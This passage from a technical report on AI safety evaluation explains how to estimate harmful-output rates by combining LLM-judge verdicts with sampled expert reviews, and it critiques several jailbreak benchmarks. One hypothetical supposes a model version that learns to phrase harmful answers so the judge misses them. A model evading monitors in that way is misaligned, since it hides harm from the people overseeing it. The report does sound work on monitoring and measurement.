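The flagged group should therefore get 23% of the 600 reviews, or about 140, and the unflagged group the other 460. This split lowers the standard error to 0.69 points. Reaching the same standard error would take about 1,100 reviews with the original 400/200 split, and about 1,320 with a simple random sample.

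Experts should still review flagged outputs at a higher rate than unflagged ones, because their labels are harder to guess. But the standard deviation of the label is only 3.5 times as large for flagged outputs, so the review rate should be 3.5 times as high, compared with 23 times in the original reviews.

Suppose the developer can now pay for another 600 reviews. The ideal split of all 1,200 would be 280 flagged and 920 unflagged. The experts have already read 400 flagged outputs, so all the new reviews should go to unflagged ones. This lowers the standard error to 0.50 points, whereas repeating the original split of 400 flagged and 200 unflagged would lower it only to 0.66.

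The formula uses the harmful shares that the reviews are meant to measure, but rough guesses are good enough. The Wilson interval for the missed-harm rate ran from 0.8% to 5.0%, and the formula gives 194 flagged reviews at the low end and 98 at the high end. A developer who chose 140 would get a standard error within about 2% of the lowest possible at either end.

The exception is a guess of zero, which the developer would get if the experts had found no misses. The formula would then set *S*₀ to zero and assign every review to the flagged group. The developer should instead use a nonzero rate that the data do not rule out. A missed-harm rate of 1%, for example, would give 180 flagged and 420 unflagged reviews.

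### Reviews for other purposes

Neyman allocation as used here is best for estimating the harmful rate but can be poor for estimating anything else. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that 600 reviews would give under four splits.

| Flagged / unflagged | Harmful rate | Sensitivity | Precision | Harmful outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 0 | No estimate | No estimate | 2.0 | 360 |
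| 400 / 200 | 0.93 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 244 |
| 140 / 460 | 0.69 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 93 |
| 63 / 537 | 0.74 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 49 |

A team that wants to measure the judge's precision, or wants harmful examples for training the next model, should review flagged outputs. Most of the 460 unflagged reviews would be useless to that team, since they would turn up only about nine harmful outputs. For estimating the harmful rate, though, the roughly 451 harmless outputs matter as much as the harmful ones, because they limit how many of the unread outputs could plausibly be harmful.

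Estimating sensitivity requires reviewing even more unflagged outputs, and the last row shows the best split for it. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and sensitivity to meet the EU's vague requirement to disclose "accuracy". They also treat the cost of labelling as a legal matter, because an excessive burden would interfere with a company's freedom to conduct its business.

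### Minimum review probabilities

If the judge returns a score, the developer can set a separate review probability for each output. For an estimate that adds weighted residuals to predictions, the best probability is proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the output's chance of being harmful. An output with a 50% chance of being harmful should be about five times as likely to go to an expert as one with a 1% chance.

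This rule depends on knowing *m* where it is smallest. In the version of the example that splits the unflagged outputs by score, experts read 50 of the 8,000 low-scoring outputs and found nothing harmful. Based on that result, Neyman allocation would give the low-scoring group none of the next 600 reviews. But 50 reviews are too few to distinguish a harmful rate of zero from a rate of one in 1,000, at which the group should get 181 reviews, or one in 100, at which it should get 346.

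Very small review probabilities are risky even when they are correct. Suppose a single harmful output has a review probability of 1 in 5,000. Nobody reviews it in 4,999 draws out of 5,000, and the estimate is then too low by one output. In the remaining draw, it counts as 5,000 outputs and adds 50 percentage points to the estimated harmful rate of a 10,000-output log. The estimate is right on average, but this output contributes a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points, more than the whole standard error under Neyman allocation. The calculated standard error would almost never include this contribution, because the output is so rarely reviewed.

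A minimum review probability limits how much uncertainty a single output can add to the estimate. With a minimum of 1 in 100, the same output would contribute a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Applying that minimum to all 8,000 low-scoring outputs would take about 80 reviews.

Dobi and colleagues simulated the effect of relying too heavily on a risk score when sampling. Their artificial platform had 300,000 items, 0.5% of which violated a policy, and each simulated sample had 10,000 draws. An item's sampling weight was its number of views times its score raised to a power. Raising the power from 0, which ignores the score, to 1 increased the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the intervals 46% narrower. A power of 2 narrowed them by about another 15%. At a power of 4, a fifth of the sample violated the policy, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide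 as at a power of 1, because a few items with very large estimation weights dominated each estimate. The simulation also used the small constant that keeps every item eligible, but its value of one millionth was too small to limit those weights adequately.

Pinterest checks for this on its dashboards using Kish's effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 235 for the developer's original 600 reviews and 530 for the 140/460 split. Reviews should not be chosen to maximize it, because it doesn't reflect how many harmful outputs the sample contains. A simple random sample has the maximum value of 600 but gives a worse estimate than Neyman allocation. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less informative, the effective sample size barely changed while the intervals grew by up to 63%, so they also track the number of violating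 items.

### Sampling in waves

A developer with no earlier reviews can estimate the rates it needs from a pilot. Suppose experts read 150 flagged and 150 unflagged outputs and find that 90 of the flagged and 3 of the unflagged ones are harmful. At those rates, the best split of 600 reviews is again 140 flagged and 460 unflagged. The pilot already covered more than 140 flagged outputs, so all 300 reviews in the second wave go to unflagged ones. The final split of 150 and 450 gives a standard error of 0.69 percentage points, the same as if the developer had known the rates from the start.

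Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, tested such a design on 2,012 patient records from the HIV clinic mentioned earlier. They wanted to estimate the odds ratio between having an AIDS-related illness within a year of starting treatment and having been treated before joining the clinic. Both variables were recorded with errors. The database listed the illness for 8% of patients, and most of those entries were wrong. Because the clinic had checked every record, the researchers could simulate audits of 200 patients and compare the results with the odds ratio from the fully checked records.

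Their two-wave design first audited 100 patients, spread as evenly as possible over the four combinations of recorded entries, then used the results to search for the best way to allocate the other 100. The variance was 86% lower than with a simple random sample, but only 14% lower than with an even split of all 200 across the four groups. Most of the gain therefore came from auditing enough patients in the rare groups, which doesn't require a pilot. In separate simulations, a third wave made little difference, and the adaptive design helped least when the database entries predicted the true values poorly.

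With a small pilot, the search for the second-wave allocation can fail, as it did in 40 of 1,000 simulated audits of the clinic. In the researchers' other simulations, such failures arose when the pilot had missed a whole type of error, for example by containing no false negatives. Requiring at least ten audits in each group reduces this risk. An earlier audit can also inform the first wave. For a study in five countries, the researchers planned to use an earlier audit of just 40 patients this way, then update the design with new results because they did not fully trust the old ones.

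### Weights that survive adaptation

When the results of the first wave of reviews determine the second, simply pooling the two can bias the estimate. Suppose experts review 50 unflagged outputs in a pilot. If they find any harmful ones, they review another 300 unflagged outputs, and if they find none, the developer stops there. If 2% of unflagged outputs are actually harmful, the pilot will find none 36% of the time, and the estimate will stay at zero. When the pilot finds too many by chance, the next 300 reviews tend to bring the estimate back toward 2%. The pooled estimate would therefore average about 1.4%.

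Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by letting each wave produce its own estimate for the whole log and averaging the estimates in proportions fixed beforehand. For two waves with review probabilities π₁ and π₂ and proportions *c*₁ and *c*₂, the weights are

- *c*₁ / π₁ for an output reviewed in the first wave
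- *c*₂ / [(1 − π₁) × π₂] for an output reviewed in the second.

The factor 1 − π₁ corrects for the outputs that the first wave already removed from the pool. If an unflagged output has a 1 in 92 chance of review in the first wave and a 1 in 30 chance in the second, and the waves count for a quarter and three quarters of the estimate, its weight is 23 if it is reviewed in the first wave and about 22.7 if it is reviewed in the second. Because the developer sets the second probability before the second draw, that probability may depend on anything the first wave found, and each wave's estimate is still right on average.

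The guarantee requires that every output the experts have not yet read keep some chance of review in each wave, so the developer cannot drop a group after a pilot finds no harmful outputs in it. The proportions must also stay fixed, even if one wave is much more informative than another.

Kluger and Bates tested the design on four problems with real data and one with artificial data, running 1,000 simulations for each setting. The first wave, a quarter or a third of the labels, was a random sample. Later waves favoured cases where the prediction seemed likely to distort the estimate most. The design did as well as random sampling with up to 1.8 times as many labels. Using six waves instead of two helped modestly in some experiments, but using 26 brought no visible further benefit. The 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, slightly less often in one experiment. These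 experiments estimated regression coefficients and a quantile, so they provide little evidence about how the intervals behave with four misses in 200 reviews.

### Active inference and OPAL

Machine-learning researchers arrived at similar designs by asking which labels a model is least able to predict. In 2024, Zrnic and Candès introduced active statistical inference, which gives each case a labelling probability proportional to the model's uncertainty and then corrects the predictions with weighted residuals. The method can set all the probabilities at once, or take cases one at a time and retrain the model as labels come in. Taking cases one at a time suits a live stream of outputs. For a fixed log, reviewing in waves has the advantage that experts can return to outputs they passed over earlier.

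*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes the uncertainty measure for yes-or-no labels as twice the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*. If review probabilities are proportional to this measure, an output with a 1% chance of harm is 50 times less likely to reach an expert than one with a 50% chance, compared with five times less likely under the square-root rule. The standard remedy is to give equal weight to these probabilities and uniform sampling, which also protects against confident errors by the model. But the best weighting depends on labels that haven't been collected yet.

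OPAL, short for Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels, replaces the fixed rule with a smooth curve that maps uncertainty to labelling probability. It chooses the curve that minimizes the estimated variance of the final answer within the labelling budget. Smoothing makes the method less sensitive to individual uncertainty scores that are very inaccurate.

Ma and Candès compared OPAL with the older rule, uniform sampling with predictions, and labels alone:

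- On chest X-rays from 19,596 patients, they estimated how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between people under and over 40. OPAL was worth nearly three times as many labels as it used, the best of the four methods.
- On 932 breast cancer samples, the classifier missed many cases of the subtype in question. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty did about as well as using labels alone, while OPAL still did better.
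- On 2,300 news headlines about global warming, a language model supplied both the predictions and its stated confidence. OPAL came out ahead even when it set all its probabilities at once and the older rule could adapt.
- On protein data, both adaptive methods sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow when the budget was below about 500 labels.

The size of these gains would not carry over directly to estimating a harmful rate. All four tests estimated an odds ratio between two groups, and Ma and Candès point out that unequal groups inflate the measured advantage because the baseline assigns few labels to the smaller group. By the same measure, plain Neyman allocation makes the developer's 600 reviews equivalent to 2.2 times as many random ones. A flexible curve could improve on that if the judge's scores separate risky unflagged outputs from safe ones, but the developer would have to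 estimate the curve's shape from very few harmful outputs that the judge missed.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has run its daily sampling for over a year to measure the share of views that go to content violating a policy. The system draws about 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy. Using the score multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone.

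The risk score affects only which items the system samples. If the score becomes outdated, the weights still correct for the sampling, so the intervals get wider but the estimate doesn't drift. In the simulation with a badly degraded score, the bias stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side to confirm that they give the same estimate within sampling error.

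A language model labels the sampled items instead of an expert, and weighting cannot correct its mistakes. The weights account for the items left out of the sample, but the formula assumes each sampled item's label is correct. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy that 0.1% of views violate. If the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the estimated rate would be 0.19%, almost double the true rate.

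Pinterest handles this with expert checks. Before a metric goes live, the language model must perform well enough on a set labelled by policy specialists. Afterwards, people label a random subsample of the daily items, drawn with the same kind of weights, to track the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The team normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect.

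The second trigger matters because the first doesn't measure missed violations. If false alarms stayed just under the limit but the model caught only half of all violations, the reported rate would be about 56% of the true one. Models also differ in the share of violations they catch. On one policy, Claude Opus 4.6's share was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. Switching models could therefore change an uncorrected rate even if the content stayed the same.

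The expert checks are also a probability sample, so weighted residuals offer another way to correct the language model's weighted total. If the system samples an item with a chance of 1 in 100 and then sends it to an expert with a chance of 1 in 20, its residual (the expert's label minus the model's) gets a weight of 2,000. Adding the weighted residuals to the model's total removes its average error without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The large weights make the corrected total noisy unless experts check enough items.

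When the metric jumps, specialists also review the items labeled as violating that contributed most to the estimate. This is a good way to find out what went wrong, but replacing only those items' labels would bias the rate downward, because it would remove false alarms without adding any missed violations. Pinterest instead re-estimates the error rates and corrects the affected days.

### Score buckets for experiments

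Pinterest also runs hundreds of experiments at once, comparing users who see a changed product with users who don't. Labelling fresh samples for each would cost too much. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, instead divide a model's score into ten equal ranges, or buckets, and use one labelled sample to estimate the share of content in each bucket that belongs to a category. For any group of users, the estimated rate is then

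sum over buckets of (share of the group's views in the bucket) × (category's share of that bucket)

Only the first factor needs new data, and it comes straight from the logs.

Many experiments mainly change how much high-scoring content people see, so the higher score buckets need precise estimates. The lowest bucket does too, because it can dominate the error in an overall rate. Sampling by views put about 80% of the sample in the lowest bucket and only about 2% in each of the higher ones. Multiplying the view weights by the score put at least 7% in every bucket.

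The method assumes that the share of each bucket's contents belonging to the category is the same in both arms of the experiment. Xu and colleagues report that these shares are fairly stable across user groups. They also tested the method on two filters that removed high-scoring content, comparing its estimates with fresh language-model labels for each arm. Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality, so they are illustrative.

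| Category | Drop by fresh labels | Drop by score buckets |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 points | 1.03 points |
| Second | 0.31 points | 0.49 points |

Both methods showed a clear drop, but the drop estimated from the buckets was about 50% larger than the one from the fresh labels. One bucket estimate, 0.87%, lies below the fresh labels' 95% interval of 0.91% to 1.11%, although the paper describes every bucket estimate as falling within its interval. In a test where only a menu icon changed, neither method detected an effect. Because language-model labels served as the reference throughout, these comparisons don't show how close either method came to expert judgment.

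An AI developer could also use buckets to compare two versions of a model, but the assumption is riskier there. In the running example, experts found harm in 60% of flagged outputs, 2.7% of those near the threshold and none of the low-scoring ones. Suppose a new version produces 400, 600 and 9,000 outputs in these groups. Using the old version's rates, the bucket method would estimate that 2.6% of the new version's outputs are harmful, about half the old version's 5.1%. But if the new version had learned in training to word harmful answers in ways the judge doesn't recognize, and 2% of its low-scoring outputs were harmful, the true rate would be 4.4%. The developer could not detect this from the scores alone, but a random sample of 200 low-scoring outputs from the new version would have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful output.

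## How well the corrections carry over to LLM judges

An LLM judge meets several of the assumptions behind these corrections more easily than a medical test does, but the assumption that error rates stay the same across settings is much harder to defend.

### Verdicts, review probabilities and reruns

A judge that grades nearly every output in a log can still leave enough ungraded to distort the measured harmful rate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested combinations of safeguards on harmful requests and used a language model to grade the responses. The grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses (3%). A second grader found 167 of the 240 harmful, and most of them came from conditions in which harm was common. Counting all 240 as harmless would have lowered the measured harmful rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected safeguard.

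A developer can also set the review probabilities in a script and log them, whereas doctors often choose patients for a biopsy partly on impressions they don't write down.

Rerunning a judge also costs little. Fiedler notes that when a provider updates the judge, the developer can run the new version on outputs that experts have already labelled and measure its error rates without buying new labels. Reruns also show how stable the verdicts are. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 6,474 pairs of identical requests to one fixed version of their grader, at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. In 4.7% of the pairs, the two verdicts differed on whether the response was harmful. They therefore had the grader judge each response five times and took the majority verdict. A developer who does this has to apply the same rule to the labelled outputs and the rest of the log, because a majority of five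 can have different error rates from a single judgment.

### Error rates that do not fit the log

A sensitivity and specificity taken from another evaluation must also hold for the new outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* justifies this assumption by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompting strategy on both sets of data. But the outputs may be quite different even when the judge is the same.

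A benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons shows how badly borrowed rates can fit. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how often eight models respond harmfully to plain requests and to versions rewritten to get around their safeguards. They checked their judge, a group of language models, on 859 responses that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged 18.65% of responses to the rewritten requests. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives

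*h* = (0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = −42%

A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, so at least one of the rates must have been different in the benchmark. The mismatch is even clearer for plain requests about violent crime, where the judge flagged 1.56% of responses, or 3 out of 192. At the measured false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 73 if all 192 were harmless.

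The labelled responses came from 15 base requests and 12 models, compared with 264 base requests and 8 models in the benchmark. They may also have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may vary by attack, type of harm and model, and that readers should not treat the absolute rates as precise.

They grade each model by dividing its flagged rate by that of a reference model, which is meant to cancel some of the error the two rates share. Some of that error would remain even if the judge's error rates were the same for both models. Suppose two models have true harmful rates of 10% and 5%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 97% on both. It would flag 9.9% and 6.5% of their outputs, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2, because false alarms add about three percentage points to each rate.

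### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges stay reliable when the attack, the tested model or the kind of harm changes. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to four open models using five attack methods. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and those rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers did 2,370 of the ratings themselves. Hired labellers did the rest after passing a short quiz.

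They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main accuracy comparison, they selected 2,746 responses so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' accuracy averaged 57% according to the text, but 53% according to a figure caption.

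| What changed | Judge | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model, with unmodified requests | HarmBench classifier | 45% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, 58% on Gemma 27B |
| Attack method, on Llama-3.1-8B | JailJudge | AUROC from 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Harmful request | Average of all four | 70% accuracy on the 41 easiest requests |

AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Moving the flagging threshold can't fix a judge with an AUROC near 0.5. If every request counts equally, an overall accuracy of 57% implies an accuracy of about 48% on the other 59 requests. Dropping those 59 would make the judges look better, but the harmful rate would then apply only to an easier set of requests.

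On a half-harmful set, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one. For the HarmBench classifier, J is 0.16 on Gemma 27B and −0.10 on Llama-3.1-8B. A negative J means the flagged rate falls when the harmful rate rises. If the true harmful rate on Llama rose by 10 points, the flagged rate would fall by 1 point, and correcting with Gemma's J would give an estimated fall of about 6 points in the harmful rate.

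These figures cover only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. People did not label the rest because that would mostly have confirmed refusals. The figures therefore do not show that the judges would perform at chance on a whole log. People labelled 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), but the paper swaps the two percentages.

Leaving out plain refusals makes a judge look much worse than it would on a full log. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, 216 of those are harmful, and the other 9,000 are harmless refusals. People label only the flagged responses. On these, a second judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 57%, so its J is 0.14. It also correctly passes 99% of the refusals, so on the full log its specificity rises to 96% and its J to 0.53.

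The study is stronger evidence against using extra judges in place of expert labels. On responses where only one of the other three judges agreed with the human label, the fourth was right 34% to 45% of the time. If the judges erred independently, the fourth judge's accuracy would not have dropped on these responses. A majority vote would therefore repeat many of the individual judges' errors.

The researchers multiply the flagged rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful outputs the judge missed, so it gives a lower bound on the harmful rate, as reviewing only flagged outputs does. In their example, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

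Such reversals arise partly because evaluators often count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any response the attack produces. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such responses. The same judge will therefore have a much higher false-alarm rate per request for an attack that produces 100 responses per request than for an attack that produces one.

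### Borrowed rates and fresh labels

Suppose a developer measures a judge's sensitivity as 72% and its specificity as 97% on ordinary conversations, then runs an evaluation in which half of the prompts are attacks. On the attacks, the judge's sensitivity is the same but its specificity is only 90%. If 7.2% of outputs are harmful for both kinds of prompt, the judge flags 11.2% of all outputs. Correcting this rate with the sensitivity and specificity from ordinary conversations gives (11.2 − 3)/69, or 11.9%, which overstates the harmful rate by nearly two thirds.

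Now suppose experts review random samples of the flagged and unflagged outputs from the same evaluation. With enough reviews, they will find that 46.2% of the flagged outputs and 2.3% of the unflagged ones are harmful. Weighting by group size gives

*h* = 0.112 × 0.462 + 0.888 × 0.023 = 7.2%

The reviewed outputs contain the same mix of attacks and ordinary prompts as the groups they represent, so the calculation does not use the error rates from ordinary conversations. The developer does not even need to know that the judge does worse on attacks.

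Fresh labels can still be an unlucky sample. In Fiedler's biology test, where the shared calibration set described earlier was misleading, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma as more accurate than Qwen. But it estimated the gap at 13 to 15 percentage points when the true gap was 4.8, and three of its four intervals lay entirely above the true value. All four estimates compare the same two models on the same subject, so they are not four independent failures.

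### FAR.AI's 600 reviewed outputs

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested how well models' safeguards prevent harmful responses about weapons and cyberattacks. Its judge flags a response only if three scores from GPT-5.4-mini all reach set thresholds. FAR.AI checked the judge on a sample that partly depended on the judge's own verdicts.

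Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers selected 400 responses, balanced between flagged and unflagged. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely gave harmful responses, they drew 200 at random. The following table is derived from their final error counts.

| Models and verdict | Reviewed | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Gemini, flagged | 194 | 188 | 6 |
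| Grok and Gemini, unflagged | 206 | 58 | 148 |
| Claude and GPT, flagged | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude and GPT, unflagged | 198 | 0 | 198 |
| All | 600 | 246 | 354 |

Timm and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.3% (8/354) and a false-negative rate of 23.6% (58/246). They describe no reweighting, and the rates match the raw counts, which indicates that they did none. The rates therefore describe this mix of 600 responses and depend on how many of each kind the researchers chose.

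For Grok and Gemini, the precision of 97% and the missed-harm rate of 28% are more useful if the reviewed responses are representative of their verdict groups. The share of harmful responses the judge missed then depends on how often it flagged responses in the full set.

| Share of all responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 4.1% | 63% |
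| 20% | 54% | 1.1% | 42% |
| 10% | 72% | 0.5% | 35% |

The published 23.6% is close to the right miss rate for these two models only if the judge flagged about half of their responses. At lower flag rates, the judge would miss much more than 23.6% of the harm.

The 200 random responses from Claude and GPT contained no harmful ones, so they can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity on those models. By the rule of three, they do give an upper limit of about 3% on the share of each model's responses that were harmful. The validation sample did not include three of the four models in the report's main results (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5).

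Timm and colleagues acknowledge the high miss rate but argue that it does not affect comparisons between models. Their evidence is weak because they could measure a miss rate for only two models, 25% for Gemini and 23% for Grok. The judge's miss rate varied more by type of harm. It was 33% for harmful biology responses and 11% for harmful cyber responses, though these rates also come from unweighted counts.

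That difference matters because the main results depend on whether the judge flags at least 75% of the responses in a domain. If the judge misses a third of harmful biology responses, it would on average flag only 67% of the biology responses even if every one were harmful. A result below 75% could therefore be due to the judge's misses rather than the model's safeguards.

The final error rates may also be slightly too low, because reviewers rechecked only the 84 responses on which the judge and the first label disagreed. They did this blind and changed 18 labels, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. A second look at the other 516 responses might have turned some agreements into disagreements. Rechecking a random sample of them would have shown roughly how many.

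### Contested outputs in the layered-safeguards study

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose most of their 618 responses for human review because their grader had trouble with them. The grader's five judgments had split on 341, and it had declined to judge 197. The other 80, half of them flagged, were a random sample of the responses on which all five judgments agreed. One of the two labelled all 618 without seeing the grader's verdicts.

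| Why the response was reviewed | Reviewed | Human label matched the automated one |
|---|---|---|
| Split judgments | 341 | 56% |
| No verdict from the first grader | 197 | 77% (second grader) |
| Unanimous judgments | 80 | 79% |

Across the whole sample, the automated labels had a precision of 85% (342 out of 402) and a sensitivity of 69% (342 out of 494). Alotaibi and Ahmed say that these figures "describe the sample and not the corpus", because the sample contains so many difficult responses.

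The design could support an estimate for all the responses, since it covers every contested response from the main run and a random sample of the rest. Because the selection was recorded, weighting would work. The estimate would require the number of unanimous responses with each verdict and the number of human disagreements in each half of the 80-response sample. Even then, each of those 80 labels might have to represent many responses.

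The researchers instead replaced the automated label wherever they had a human one, which was the case for 584 of the 2,400 responses in their main comparison. This changed 153 labels to harmful and 60 to harmless, raising the overall harmful rate by 3.9 percentage points. The result helps check whether their conclusions depended on the contested labels, but it is not a corrected rate for all 2,400 responses. The other 1,816 kept their automated labels, and the reviewer had disagreed with 17 of the 80 unanimous verdicts.

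### Several outputs from one prompt

AI evaluations often collect several outputs from each prompt. These outputs are not independent, because a prompt that gets one harmful answer is more likely than average to get another.

Suppose experts review *m* outputs from each prompt and *n* outputs in total. Each label has variance σ², and any two labels from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. Each prompt then contributes *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ² to the variance of the total. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

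(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect. With three reviewed outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.6. The standard error rises by 26%, and 600 reviews provide about as much information as 375 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, measured a correlation of 0.258 between outputs from the same prompt. Its 2,400 outputs, 20 per prompt, were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. For harmful requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the request accounted for 69% of the variance, on the log-odds scale, in whether a response was harmful on one model and 50% on another.

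On three common benchmarks, standard errors that account for related questions were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

Whether the adjustment applies depends on how the developer drew the outputs and what the rate describes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that correlation within groups is not enough to require the adjustment. In the running example, a script drew individual outputs at random from each verdict group in a fixed log, so the standard error of 0.93 points is correct for that log. If the script had drawn prompts and sent the experts three outputs from each, the factor of 1.6 would raise the standard error to about 1.2 points.

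When estimating the rate for the process that produced the log, the standard error also has to include uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Suppose the 10,000 outputs came from 500 prompts with 20 outputs each. If verdicts on outputs from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the flagged rate alone would be 0.70 percentage points instead of 0.27. Collecting more outputs from the same prompts would barely reduce this error.

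The simplest way to allow for all this is to resample whole prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Bring along every output from each drawn prompt, with its verdict, expert label and review weight.
3. Recalculate the whole estimate, including group sizes and any tuned quantities.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

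When comparing two models on the same prompts, each draw should keep both models' outputs for a prompt together. If the models tend to struggle with the same prompts, pairing them this way makes the estimated difference more precise.

Resampling needs enough prompts. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for cluster-adjusted standard errors. With fewer groups, these standard errors tend to be too small. The 859 labels that Maple and colleagues used to check their judge came from only 15 base requests. If the judge's errors on the same request had a correlation of just 0.1, those labels would carry as much information as about 130 independent ones.

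Rare misses cause a further problem. If all four misses in the running example came from one prompt, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to four. About 37% of the resamples would omit that prompt and so give an estimated missed-harm rate of zero.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test that finds no harm. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that at a harm rate of 1%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of observing no harm below 5%. This assumes that the trials are approximately independent. If the 299 outputs came from about 100 prompts, with a correlation of 0.3 between outputs from the same prompt, they would provide as much information as about 187 independent outputs, and the upper limit on the harm rate would be roughly 1.6% instead of 1%.

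### What a report must state

Percentages alone are not enough to check a corrected rate. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), human and automated labels agreed on 234 of 270 responses. The paper reports a precision of 94.4% for the judge, a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. The last two rates equal 10 and 26 out of 270, which add up to the 36 disagreements, so both appear to use the full sample as the denominator.

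The precision implies about 169 correct alarms, which leaves about 65 correct passes. Dividing the false alarms by the number of truly harmless responses, and the misses by the number of truly harmful ones, gives an error rate of about 13% for each. If the judge flagged 30% of a log, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a harmful rate of 30.3% with the published figures and 22.7% with the recalculated ones. Publishing the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct passes and misses would have prevented the confusion.

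A reader who wants to check a corrected rate needs the following:

- the definition of harm, the model version, the period, and the numbers of prompts and outputs
- the judge's version, prompt and threshold, the number of judgments per output, and what happened to outputs without a verdict
- how outputs reached the experts, with the review probability for each group and the numbers sent and returned
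- the size of each group in the log, and the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs that experts found in it
- the raw flagged rate, the formula used to correct it, and the result before any negative value became zero
- whether the expert labels came from this evaluation, and whether anyone also used them to choose or tune the judge
- how the interval was calculated, whether it describes this log or the process behind it, and whether it allows for several outputs per prompt.

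A comparison of models needs these counts for each model, and Fiedler adds that it should state whether the models shared any calibration labels.

In the running example, a reader could calculate the 6.64% estimate from the review counts for each verdict group, but not from the judge's sensitivity and specificity among the 600 reviewed outputs.

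## When expert labels are wrong or experts disagree

The estimates so far have treated expert labels as correct, but when harm is rare, even a low rate of expert error can change the result a lot. Suppose experts wrongly label 1% of harmless outputs as harmful. In the running example, they labeled four of the 200 unflagged outputs they reviewed as harmful, and about two of those labels would be false. Each of the four counts as 46 outputs in the stratified estimate, so two false labels would add 92 outputs to the estimated number of harmful outputs, or about 0.9 percentage points to the harmful rate. If the experts' error rate were 2%, all four labels could be false.

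The same errors matter little among the flagged outputs. One percent of the 160 or so harmless ones is fewer than two labels, and each label counts as only two outputs. Removing the expected errors from both groups lowers the estimate from 6.64% to 5.7%. Overlooked harm changes the estimate less, even at an error rate ten times as high. If experts missed 10% of harmful outputs in each group, the true total would be 664/0.9, or about 738, and the rate would be 7.4%.

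Expert errors also distort the judge's measured accuracy. If experts mislabelled 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, the judge's true sensitivity would be 84%, not the measured 72%, because about half of its apparent misses would be harmless outputs that the experts mislabelled. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes the same effect in medicine, where a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are if researchers assume that the physician is always right.

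### Slips and differences of opinion

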